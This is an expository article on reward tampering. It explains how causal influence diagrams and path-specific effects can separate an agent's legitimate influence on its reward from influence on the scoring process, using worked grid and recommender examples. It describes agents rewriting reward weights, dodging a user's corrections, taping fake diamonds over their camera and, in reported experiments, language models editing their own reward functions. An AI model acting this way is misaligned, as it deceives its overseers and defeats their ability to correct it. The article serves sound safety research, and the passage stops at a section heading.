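# Path-specific causal effects as a test for reward tampering

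## Rewards, causal models and influence diagrams

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by an artificial agent on the process that computes its own reward. A reinforcement learning agent can often get more reward either by doing the task its designer intended or by changing whatever scores the task. One proposal for telling these apart uses causal modelling to trace the paths by which an action affects the reward. It counts influence along paths the designer intended as legitimate and influence along other paths as tampering.

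### Reward and the process that computes it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent through rewards. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, which in the standard model (a Markov decision process) depends only on the previous state, the action and chance. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions from states. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

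$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Because the agent maximises the sum of these discounted rewards, an action that earns nothing now is still worth taking if it raises later rewards enough. Changing the scoring early in an episode is one such action.

In the textbook model, the reward is a fixed function of state and action, and the agent cannot alter it. In a real system, machinery has to compute the reward, and that machinery is part of the same world as the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this machinery the reward process. It includes a scoring rule, typically a computer program running nearby, the sensors that feed the rule, and often some way for people to update the rule. The agent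 can tamper with any of these when it acts in the environment where the reward process runs.

People are part of the reward process when their judgements supply the reward. This is now common, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on human feedback has become central to large models. Such feedback can go wrong with or without tampering. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) gives the example of a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points. The agent can benefit from this mistake without having altered the rater's standards. The paper contrasts this with a recommender system that changes the people who do the scoring, by shifting its users' moods and preferences so that they engage more.

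Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore distinguish two rewards. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designer wants done. The observed reward is the one the reward process actually delivers, and it is the only one the agent receives. They illustrate the gap with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. The observed reward uses two adjustable weights:

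$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each weight is a tile on the grid that flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out wrong and favour rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal standard agent sets both weights to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Once one diamond and two rocks are in the goal area, the observed reward is 3 per step and the intended reward is −1.

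The two rewards can also diverge when the reward process is left untouched. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of an agent that is rewarded for making paperclips and turns the whole world into a paperclip factory, because its reward rule lacks the necessary constraints. The wider problem is usually called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Reward tampering is narrower and involves changing the reward process itself, as the agent on the grid does when it rewrites the rule. The paperclip agent games its reward without tampering, because it exploits a bad rule without changing it.

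### Structural causal models

Separating the routes by which an action affects reward requires a model of what causes what. Data on which events tend to occur together are not enough to supply one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Work on agent incentives mostly states these assumptions as a structural causal model, a form developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

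A structural causal model has a set of variables, a function for each variable, and a probability distribution over noise terms. Each function takes the variable's direct causes (its parents) and the variable's own noise term, and returns the variable's value. All the randomness is in the noise terms, which are independent of one another and stand for factors outside the model. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, which must contain no cycles, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

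Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use an example with three variables. A recommender system shows a user posts (D), the posts affect the user's opinion (O), and posts and opinion together affect the number of clicks (U). Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, let O be 1 if the user holds strong opinions and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

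$$O = \max(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = D + 3O + \varepsilon_U.$$

The noise term ε_O is 1 for the 20% of users who hold strong opinions whatever they read, and 0 for everyone else. ε_U is the number of stray clicks, which averages 1. Political posts give everyone strong opinions. They attract one extra click directly, and a strong opinion adds three more.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(D=0), a fifth of users hold strong opinions, and the expected number of clicks is 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. Under do(D=1), all users do, and the expected number is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Switching from apolitical to political posts adds 3.4 clicks on average.

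Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose the system shows political posts to a random half of its users. Of those who hold strong opinions afterwards, five in six saw political posts, so a strong opinion is good evidence about what a user read. If some outside event gives a user strong opinions (the intervention do(O=1)), the chance that this user saw political posts is still one half. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Machine Learning* that conditioning on an observation selects the cases in which the variable happened to have that value, while an intervention concerns what would happen to the whole population if someone set it.

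A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention. A subscript marks the intervention, so U_{D=1} is the number of clicks under do(D=1). The noise terms keep their values when the intervention changes, so we can ask "what if" about a single user. For a user whose opinions were strong anyway, political posts add exactly one click. For any other user they add four, one directly and three through the change of opinion. The average over all users, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4, is again 3.4. This approach requires the modeller to supply a deterministic function for every variable, and Hammond, Everitt and colleagues warn in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that such relationships are often hard to determine in practice.

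A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The example has two directed paths from posts to clicks, posts → clicks and posts → opinion → clicks. The sequence opinion ← posts → clicks is not a directed path, because its arrows point in different directions. It can produce a correlation between opinion and clicks, but it carries no influence from one to the other. If no directed path runs from X to Y, changing X cannot change Y. A directed path makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the function for Y may give the same output whatever its inputs are.

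### Adding an agent to the model

The recommender model needed some function for the posts, and a coin flip served. A learning system chooses that function itself, in whatever way brings it the most reward. A causal influence diagram accommodates this by leaving the agent's choice open. It is a causal graph with three types of node:

| Node | Usual shape | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Square | An action the agent chooses |
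| Utility | Diamond | A quantity the agent tries to maximise; with several, their expected sum |
| Chance | Circle | Any other variable |

In the recommender's diagram the posts are a decision, the user's opinion is a chance node, and the clicks are the utility.

Most arrows in such a diagram represent causal influence, as in a structural causal model. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link from something the agent can observe when it makes that decision. The policy may depend only on variables with such a link. In the fuller recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives*, the system chooses posts based on a model of the user's opinions and cannot observe the opinions directly. Similarly, if a diagram has a node for the rule the designer intended but no link from it to the agent's actions, the agent must act without knowing that rule.

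The agent's policy supplies the missing function for the decision node. Together with functions for the other nodes, it turns the influence diagram into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses work as before. According to Everitt and colleagues, the graph alone can show that an agent could gain by influencing some variable, but not how strong one incentive is compared with another. Drawing the graph also requires knowing the causal relationships, although in a designed system many of them follow from the design.

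### Two paths to the same reward

The simplest diagram of the tampering problem has one decision, one utility and two chance nodes between them. Two directed paths connect the action to the reward:

- action → work → reward
- action → scoring rule → reward

"Work" is the part of the environment that the task concerns, such as the positions of the rocks and diamonds. "Scoring rule" is the rule in force when the reward process applies it, which on the grid is the two weights. "Reward" is the observed reward, which depends on both. In longer episodes this pattern repeats at every step, and the current states of the work and the rule affect their next states. A sensor that the agent can cover or feed false input would sit where the scoring rule does, between action and reward.

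Drawing the work and the rule as separate nodes is a substantive choice. An ordinary Markov decision process would put the weight tiles and the rocks together in a single state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that, as a result, there is no fact in a standard Markov decision process about whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone must first specify which part of the world counts as that function and under what conditions they expect it to match the intended one. On the grid, those conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the weight tiles.

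Separating the two nodes shows why an agent might tamper. The scoring rule is on a directed path from action to reward, so the agent may gain by changing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention an exception: the agent gains nothing if the rule already gives the maximum reward in every state. Pushing a diamond into the goal area and flipping a weight both raise the return. An agent that maximises return compares the two only by how much they add, without treating either as cheating.

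Under the path-based proposal, the designer decides which causal paths from action to reward the agent may exploit, and training counts only the influence along those paths. A change to the scoring rule is not enough to make a path illegitimate, because a visit to the user's tile also changes the rule, and the designer wants that visit to happen. The designer also cannot just check whether the intended reward went up or down, because a designer who could compute the intended reward in every situation would have used it as the scoring rule.

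The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* attributes the counterfactual form of this analysis to Robins and Greenland and to Pearl. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a version for reward-seeking agents in a 2016 forum post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford later took up the question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared safety proposals in diagram form, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) set out a general way to train agents on path-specific effects, the effects that an action has along selected paths only.

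## Measuring an effect along chosen causal paths

Methods for measuring an effect along one causal path come from medicine and social science, where a cause often produces its effect through several paths. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* uses a standard example from Hesslow's work in the 1970s, the birth-control pill. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy, which can itself lead to thrombosis. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it measures both effects together, and the result could be close to zero even if each effect is large. Pearl (2001) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that the combined effect also depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant, while the pill's direct effect is a stable biological relationship.

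### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let D be an action, Y the outcome and M a mediator, meaning a variable on a path from D to Y. Each effect below compares some action d with a default action d̄. The total effect is the difference in the expected outcome when the action's influence runs along every path:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{d}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar d}]$$

In the recommender model, with apolitical posts as the default, the total effect of political posts is 3.4 clicks.

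One way to leave out the mediator's share is to hold M at some value m and then change the action. This gives the controlled direct effect:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{d,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar d,m}]$$

The direct effect measured this way can depend on m, the value at which we hold M. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment therefore works if we always give aspirin but does nothing if we always withhold it. The method also can't isolate the indirect effect, which passes through M, because we would have to block the arrow that runs straight from D to Y, and there is no variable on that arrow to hold fixed.

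Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, took a different approach, which does not require anyone to pick m. They let the mediator take whatever value it would have had under the default action. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the result as the effect the treatment would have had if something had blocked its influence on the mediator. Robins and Greenland's name for it is the pure direct effect. Pearl's name, the natural direct effect, is the one used here:

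$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{d,\,M_{\bar d}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar d}]$$

For Pearl's patient the natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment this patient would take no aspirin. The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. The action stays at its default, and the mediator takes the value it would have had under d:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar d,\,M_{d}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar d}]$$

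### Nested counterfactuals

These formulas introduce nested counterfactuals, which place one potential response inside another. For example, $Y_{d,\,M_{\bar d}}$ is an individual's outcome under action $d$ when the mediator takes the value it would have had for that same individual under a different action, $\bar d$.

The recommender model shows how to compute a path-specific effect. Clicks are U = D + 3O + ε_U, and opinion is O = max(D, ε_O). In this example, the user has no strong opinions unless political posts produce them (ε_O = 0) and makes one stray click (ε_U = 1).

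1. Set the posts to apolitical and compute the user's opinion, which is max(0, 0) = 0. Write this value down.
2. Set the posts to political and keep the same noise terms. In the equation for clicks, use the opinion from step 1 instead of the one that political posts would produce. The result is 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 = 2 clicks.

This user clicks once under apolitical posts. The direct effect of political posts is one click for every user. To find the indirect effect, we set this user's opinion to its value under political posts, which is 1, and compute clicks under apolitical posts: 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, three more than the default. Political posts change opinions for only 80% of users, so the indirect effect averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 clicks. Adding the direct effect of one click gives the total of 3.4.

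The two steps require the same person both to see political posts and not to see them. For this reason, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals. Experimenters cannot observe one directly by setting the action and the mediator, except in the rare cases where they can put the same subject through both conditions without the first affecting the second. Calculating one is routine in a fully specified structural causal model, but estimating it from data is harder.

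*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the same device to study agents. In one example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. One nested quantity is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. This isolates the effect that passes through attendance.

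An older use of the idea, in employment law, already separates permitted influence from forbidden influence. Pearl cites a 1996 American ruling under which the test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. An applicant's sex is allowed to affect hiring through qualifications, which employers are free to consider, but not directly. With men as the baseline, the natural direct effect is the expected change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if men had women's qualifications.

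### Pearl's definition for any set of paths

With several mediators there can be many paths, and "direct" and "indirect" no longer cover the possibilities. Pearl's general definition starts from a subgraph, a selection of arrows (edges) that the analyst wants to keep. All other edges are cut. The path-specific effect then takes four steps to compute:

1. Run the model under the default action d̄ and record the value of every variable.
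2. Modify the model. In each variable's function, leave the inputs that arrive along kept edges alone, and replace every input that arrives along a cut edge with its recorded value.
3. Run the modified model under the action d, with the same noise terms.
4. Subtract the outcome under the default action.

In symbols, the second step replaces each function $f_i$ with

$$f_i^*(\text{pa}_i, \varepsilon_i) = f_i\big(\text{pa}_i^{\text{kept}},\ (\text{pa}_i^{\text{cut}})_{\bar d},\ \varepsilon_i\big)$$

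where pa_i stands for the direct causes of variable i, and the subscript d̄ marks the values they would have under the default. The effect along the kept paths is the total effect of d in this modified model. Under the default action, the modified model gives the same values as the original, so the baseline in step 4 is the ordinary default outcome.

A cut edge still carries a value, because deleting it would leave the function without one of its inputs. Zero would be a poor substitute, since it might be an extreme value that never occurs. The edge instead carries the value it would have had under a default, and that default has to be chosen separately.

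Pearl's own illustration has two mediators. The action affects both M₁ and M₂, M₁ also affects M₂, and both affect Y. Suppose we want only the influence along D → M₁ → M₂ → Y. Holding either mediator fixed would block this path, because both have to vary for the influence to get through. Pearl instead cuts the edges D → M₂ and M₁ → Y. To put numbers on it, let

$$M_1 = 1 + D, \qquad M_2 = M_1 + D, \qquad Y = M_1 \times M_2.$$

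With D = 0 as the default, M₁, M₂ and Y all equal 1. With D = 1 they are 2, 3 and 6, so the total effect is 5. In the modified model under D = 1, M₁ is 2. M₂ uses this value and the default action, so it is 2 + 0 = 2. Y uses the new M₂ but the default M₁, so it is 1 × 2 = 2. The effect along the chosen path is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. This calculation uses two values of M₁, 2 to compute M₂ and 1 to compute Y.

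Selecting edges can keep paths that were not chosen. If two chosen paths meet at a variable and then separate again, the subgraph also contains the paths that switch from one to the other there. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines a more general operation that assigns values to whole paths, so it can distinguish the chosen paths from these combinations. For the reward problem, edges are usually enough, and Farquhar and colleagues build their training objective on Pearl's edge-based definition.

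### An example with quality and scoring weight

The diagram has two paths from action to reward, one through the work and one through the scoring rule. In a simple example, the work has quality Q, the scoring rule is a single weight W, and the reward is R = Q × W. The agent can take a default action or one of two alternatives, A and B. A does good work and doubles the weight, while B does slightly better work and leaves the weight unchanged. There is no noise, so the expectations drop out.

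| Action | Quality | Weight | Reward | Total effect | Effect through quality alone | Effect through weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises reward picks A, because 6 is more than 3.5. To measure the effect through quality alone, we keep the edges action → quality and quality → reward and cut the other two. The weight in the reward then takes its default value of 1. Action A scores 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 and action B scores 3.5 × 1 − 1 = 2.5, so B now ranks first.

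To measure the effect through weight alone, we keep the other pair of edges and use quality's default value of 1 in the reward. Action A scores 1 × 2 − 1 = 1, and B scores 0 because it does not change the weight.

### The part of the effect that belongs to neither path

Action B's effects through quality and weight add up to its total effect, 2.5 + 0 = 2.5. Action A gains 2 through quality and 1 through weight, but its total effect is 5. The remaining 2 units require both changes, because they come from applying the extra weight to the extra quality. A has two more units of quality than the default and one more unit of weight, so this adds 2 × 1 = 2.

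This remainder is the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it that does not depend on the outcome being a product. For the present example, it takes the reward with both variables changed, subtracts the two rewards with only one of them changed, and adds back the default reward:

$$6 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 2$$

In the recommender model the corresponding sum is zero, because posts and opinion contribute separately to the number of clicks. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear models, but need not in general. The gap can even be the whole effect, as in an example from Pearl and Mackenzie that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct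 and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

There are several conventions for where the interaction goes. Treat the weight as the mediator and let quality stand for everything else. Robins and colleagues give two decompositions, both from the 1992 paper, that split the total effect into exactly two parts:

| Convention | Quality's share | Weight's share | Separate interaction |
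|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect plus total indirect effect | 2 | 3 | none |
| Total direct effect plus pure indirect effect | 4 | 1 | none |
| All three parts listed | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A "pure" effect holds the other variable at its default value, while a "total" effect holds it at its value under the action. For example, the total indirect effect is what the change in weight adds when quality is already 3, which is 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* notes that each version of the direct effect holds the mediator at the same value on both sides of the comparison, and that the versions differ only in that value.

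The extra 2 units depend equally on the better work and the higher weight, so there is no arithmetical reason to prefer any of these conventions, but the choice matters when training an agent. Suppose a designer tried to remove the influence of tampering by subtracting the effect through weight alone from the total effect. Action A would score 5 − 1 = 4 and B would still score 2.5, so the agent would still choose A. A's score would also keep rising if A raised the weight further, because every unit of extra quality would earn more. Pearl's definition gives quality a share of 2 and leaves the interaction out, so the agent gains nothing from a higher weight, however good its work is.

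Even the 2 units through quality depend on the weight, because they assume its default value of 1. At a weight of 0, quality would contribute nothing. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a finer, four-way split that shows this by comparing the default with an arbitrary reference level of the mediator. With a reference weight of 0, A's controlled direct effect is 0, and both units through quality count as a "reference interaction", which arises because the weight is above 0 even when the agent doesn't change it.

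### Cutting an edge and holding a variable fixed

In the quality-and-weight example, cutting the edge from action to weight gives the same numbers as holding the weight at 1 only because the default weight never varies. Suppose the weight reflects how urgent the work is to the user, and by default is 2 on half of all days and 0 on the others. Action B still delivers quality 3.5 every day. A new action, C, does not affect the weight and delivers quality 4 on urgent days and 0 on other days. The default action delivers quality 1 every day, so its average reward is 1.

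If we cut the edge from action to weight, the weight keeps its natural variation. C earns 4 × 2 = 8 on half of the days, or 4 on average, and B earns 3.5. Their effects are 3 and 2.5, so C ranks first. If we hold the weight at 1 every day, C earns only its average quality of 2 and B earns 3.5. Their effects are 1 and 2.5, so B ranks first. Both methods stop the agent from gaining by changing the weight, but holding it fixed also removes the user's own changes to it, which the designer presumably wants the agent to respond to.

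Pearl makes the same point about a drug that causes headaches. To find out whether the drug would still work without this side effect, its manufacturer should model a world in which the path from drug to headache is deactivated and the other causes of headaches remain. A model in which nobody has a headache would be wrong, since people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them.

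Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen formally distinguish node interventions from edge interventions. A node intervention, such as do(W=1), gives a variable the same value for all its effects. An edge intervention sets the value along a particular arrow, so the variable can have different values for different effects. They recommend using edge interventions only where one can at least imagine assigning just the part of a treatment that acts along that arrow. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette, which would remove smoking's influence on any disease that smoking causes only through nicotine.

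Robins and colleagues extend this example to give another interpretation of the natural direct effect. They split smoking into two variables, exposure to nicotine and exposure to everything else in the cigarette. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other components do not affect blood pressure. Then the cross-world rate of heart attacks, among people who smoke but have a non-smoker's blood pressure, equals the rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. An ordinary experiment could measure this rate once such cigarettes existed. If these assumptions are wrong, the experiment would measure something other than the natural direct effect.

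The counterpart to action A would do the same work without changing the weight. Its total effect would be 2, the same as A's effect through quality. The agent may have no such action, because whatever produces the good work may also change the weight. The path-specific effect is still well defined, because the model specifies the reward for a quality of 3 and a weight of 1 even if no action leads to that combination.

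The cut exists only in the calculation that scores the action, so if the agent takes action A, the real weight still rises to 2. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect a variable from one that tries to keep it constant. Another action with quality 4 and weight 2 would score 3 through quality and beat B, while doubling the weight as a side effect.

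## Defining tampering by the path the influence takes

Pearl's definition works for any set of paths, so a designer cannot use it to decide which paths amount to tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues instead define tampering by what the agent does to the reward process, then use causal paths to determine whether tampering would earn the agent more reward. They use one model for tampering with the scoring rule and another for tampering with the information fed into it.

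### Changing the scoring rule

Write S_t for the state of the work at time t, θ_t for the scoring rule then in force, and θ_* for the rule the designer intended. The observed and intended rewards are

$$R_t = R(S_t;\ \theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\ \theta_*).$$

The next rule, θ_{t+1}, depends on the current rule, the intended rule, the state and the agent's action. The intended rule affects it because the user may send corrections, and the action affects it because the agent may interfere.

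Designers usually assume, sometimes without writing it down, that certain conditions will hold and that under those conditions the scoring rule will match the intended one, at least eventually. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues represent these conditions as a set of state-action pairs. The agent tampers with the rule if it influences the rule by causing one of the conditions to fail.

On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent can therefore tamper without changing any weights. If it walks around the user, it prevents a correction that the designer was relying on.

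The standard agent earns the most reward when both weights are +1. Rocks earn +1 from the start, so it needs to visit the diamond-weight tile only once. It then has to avoid the user, who would set the rock weight to −1. The agent's gain comes through the path action → scoring rule → reward, but the user cares about the rocks and diamonds and very little about the weights themselves. Longer episodes also have mixed paths, where the action changes the work, which changes the rule at a later step.

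Most of the 2021 paper's examples are hypothetical. A partly real one involves a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Denison and colleagues (2024) later trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to do so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1% of cases and under artificial training conditions, but neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

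### Changing what the rule observes

A scoring rule usually has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a GPS reading, and the designer assumes that this observation is related in some way to the features of the world that matter for the task. Write φ_t for the settings that govern the relationship:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\ \varphi_t)$$

Some variation in these settings is harmless. If the rule gets its input from the agent's camera, the image changes whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the input and the actual state of the world beyond the range the designer intended. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to make it appear that it had reached its destination.

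The definition has to refer to the features that matter for the task. A camera shows whatever is in front of its lens, even after the agent puts a picture there. The image still depends on the full state of the world in the same way as before, but it no longer shows where the diamonds are.

In a second version of the grid, the agent and the scoring rule see only four tiles, up and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile puts a fake diamond over one of the four visible tiles, and another special tile adds fake rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent can get the most observed reward without moving the real diamond, by visiting the fake-diamond tile four times and then going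 to the goal area. Its actions increase the reward through the path action → observation settings → observation → reward.

Input tampering is harder to check for than a change to the rule. The rule is typically a program, so a designer can feed it any input and look at the output. A camera's input is the state of the world, and nobody can test it on every state. However, the agent may have its own reasons to leave the input alone. If it shares a camera with the scoring rule, filling the image with fakes deprives it of information it needs for later actions. This reason doesn't apply when the rule has a separate sensor. A rule that records the agent's past actions and observations could also, in principle, withhold reward after input tampering, but it can't do so once the agent has replaced it.

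### When tampering is a means to reward

Causal paths matter for whether the agent would gain by tampering, but neither definition of tampering mentions them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use nested counterfactuals to define a related concept, the instrumental control incentive.

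Let D be the agent's decision, pa^D what it observes when deciding, 𝒰 its total utility and X some other variable. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{pa}^D\,\big].$$

The agent follows its optimal policy on both sides, but on the left X takes the value it would have had under d. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X matters to its utility, apart from the decision's other effects. In Pearl's terms, this difference is a natural indirect effect through X, with the optimal policy as the baseline instead of a default action.

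In the quality-and-weight example from the previous section, action A is optimal, with quality 3, weight 2 and a reward of 6. If the weight had been 1, as it is under action B, the reward would have been 3, so the agent has a control incentive on the weight. It also has one on quality, because the default quality of 1 would have reduced the reward to 2. The designer wants the agent to have the incentive on quality.

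Checking the inequality requires knowing the model's functions, but the graph alone shows whether a control incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of functions compatible with the graph produces it.

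The proof has two parts. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so substituting X_d changes nothing and the two sides of the inequality are equal. If there is a path, Carey and colleagues construct a model that has the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1. Giving X the value it would have had under a decision of 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0.

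A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent. The theorem also covers only one decision. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, or assume a fixed policy for all later steps.

### Three readings of the path criterion

The claim that tampering is influence along an unintended path could mean any of the following:

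- Path reading: the diagram contains a directed path from the action through the reward process to the reward.
- Incentive reading: the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable in the reward process.
- Effect reading: a particular action, compared with a default action, has a non-zero path-specific effect along the unintended path.

The path reading is the broadest, because an incentive or an effect requires a path. It applies to almost any system that learns from human feedback. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that raters have to see an agent's behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can influence their preferences even in a single interaction. An assistant that warns the rater about errors and manipulation may make such influence harder, but it doesn't remove the path. If a path were enough for tampering, every action of a system with such a path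 would count as tampering.

The incentive and effect readings can differ in both directions. Suppose the reward is again quality times weight, but cannot exceed 4. The default action has quality 1 and weight 1. The agent can instead do thorough work, with quality 8 and weight 1, or raise the weight to 2 and do work of quality 2. Both alternatives earn 4, so both are optimal. If the agent does thorough work, the weight doesn't affect the reward, because the product exceeds 4 whether the weight is 1 or 2. The definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, so there is no control incentive on the weight. An optimal agent may still raise the weight, and the effect through the weight alone is 1 × 2 − 1 = 1.

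The opposite disagreement arises when there is no cap and the agent chooses among the default, action B (quality 3.5, weight 1), and a careless action that achieves quality 4 but damages the scoring rule, lowering the weight to 0.5. B is optimal, earning a reward of 3.5 against 2 for the careless action, and it does not affect the weight. But B would have earned only 1.75 if the weight had been 0.5, as it is under the careless action. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the weight, which it satisfies by leaving the scoring rule alone.

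| Case | Path through the weight | Control incentive on the weight | Effect of the chosen action through the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped reward, agent does thorough work | yes | no | 0 |
| Capped reward, agent raises the weight | yes | no | 1 |
| Careless action available, agent picks B | yes | yes | 0 |
| Original example, agent picks A | yes | yes | 1 |

The capped case resembles a recommender system in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). The system can keep a user watching by showing either what the user likes or addictive content, and both policies are optimal. To tell such policies apart, the paper defines intention using the policy the agent actually follows. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good with that outcome guaranteed. An agent can intend several outcomes together if no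 smaller set of them meets this condition.

This definition separates the two policies in the capped case when the default is the other action. The default would earn 4 with both quality 2 and weight 2, and less with only one of them. An agent that raises the weight therefore intends to raise it. For an agent that does thorough work, guaranteeing quality 8 is enough, so its intention does not include the weight. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, so this difference cannot be seen from the diagram alone.

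An observer can also test for intention by fixing an outcome from outside and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. The agent kept heading for the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, which indicates that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. To test for tampering, an experimenter could set the weight to 2 in advance and check whether the agent still goes to change it. Inferring intention this way requires assuming that the agent and the experimenter share a causal model of the environment.

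In the table, the effect reading identifies exactly the two cases in which the agent raised the weight. It does worse on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the same arrows carry both the user's corrections and the agent's tampering. Suppose that one rock is already in the goal area and the default is to stand still. Visiting the user lowers the rock's contribution from +1 to −1, an effect of −2 per step through the rule, although the visit is not tampering. Detouring around the user to collect more rocks leaves the weights as they would have been under the default, so the detour has no effect through the rule, although it is tampering. If the default is instead to visit the user, the effect reading classifies both correctly, since the visit has no effect and the detour has an effect of +2. The effect reading thus matches the definition of tampering only if the default includes the corrections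 the designer expects.

### Exploiting a faulty rule without changing it

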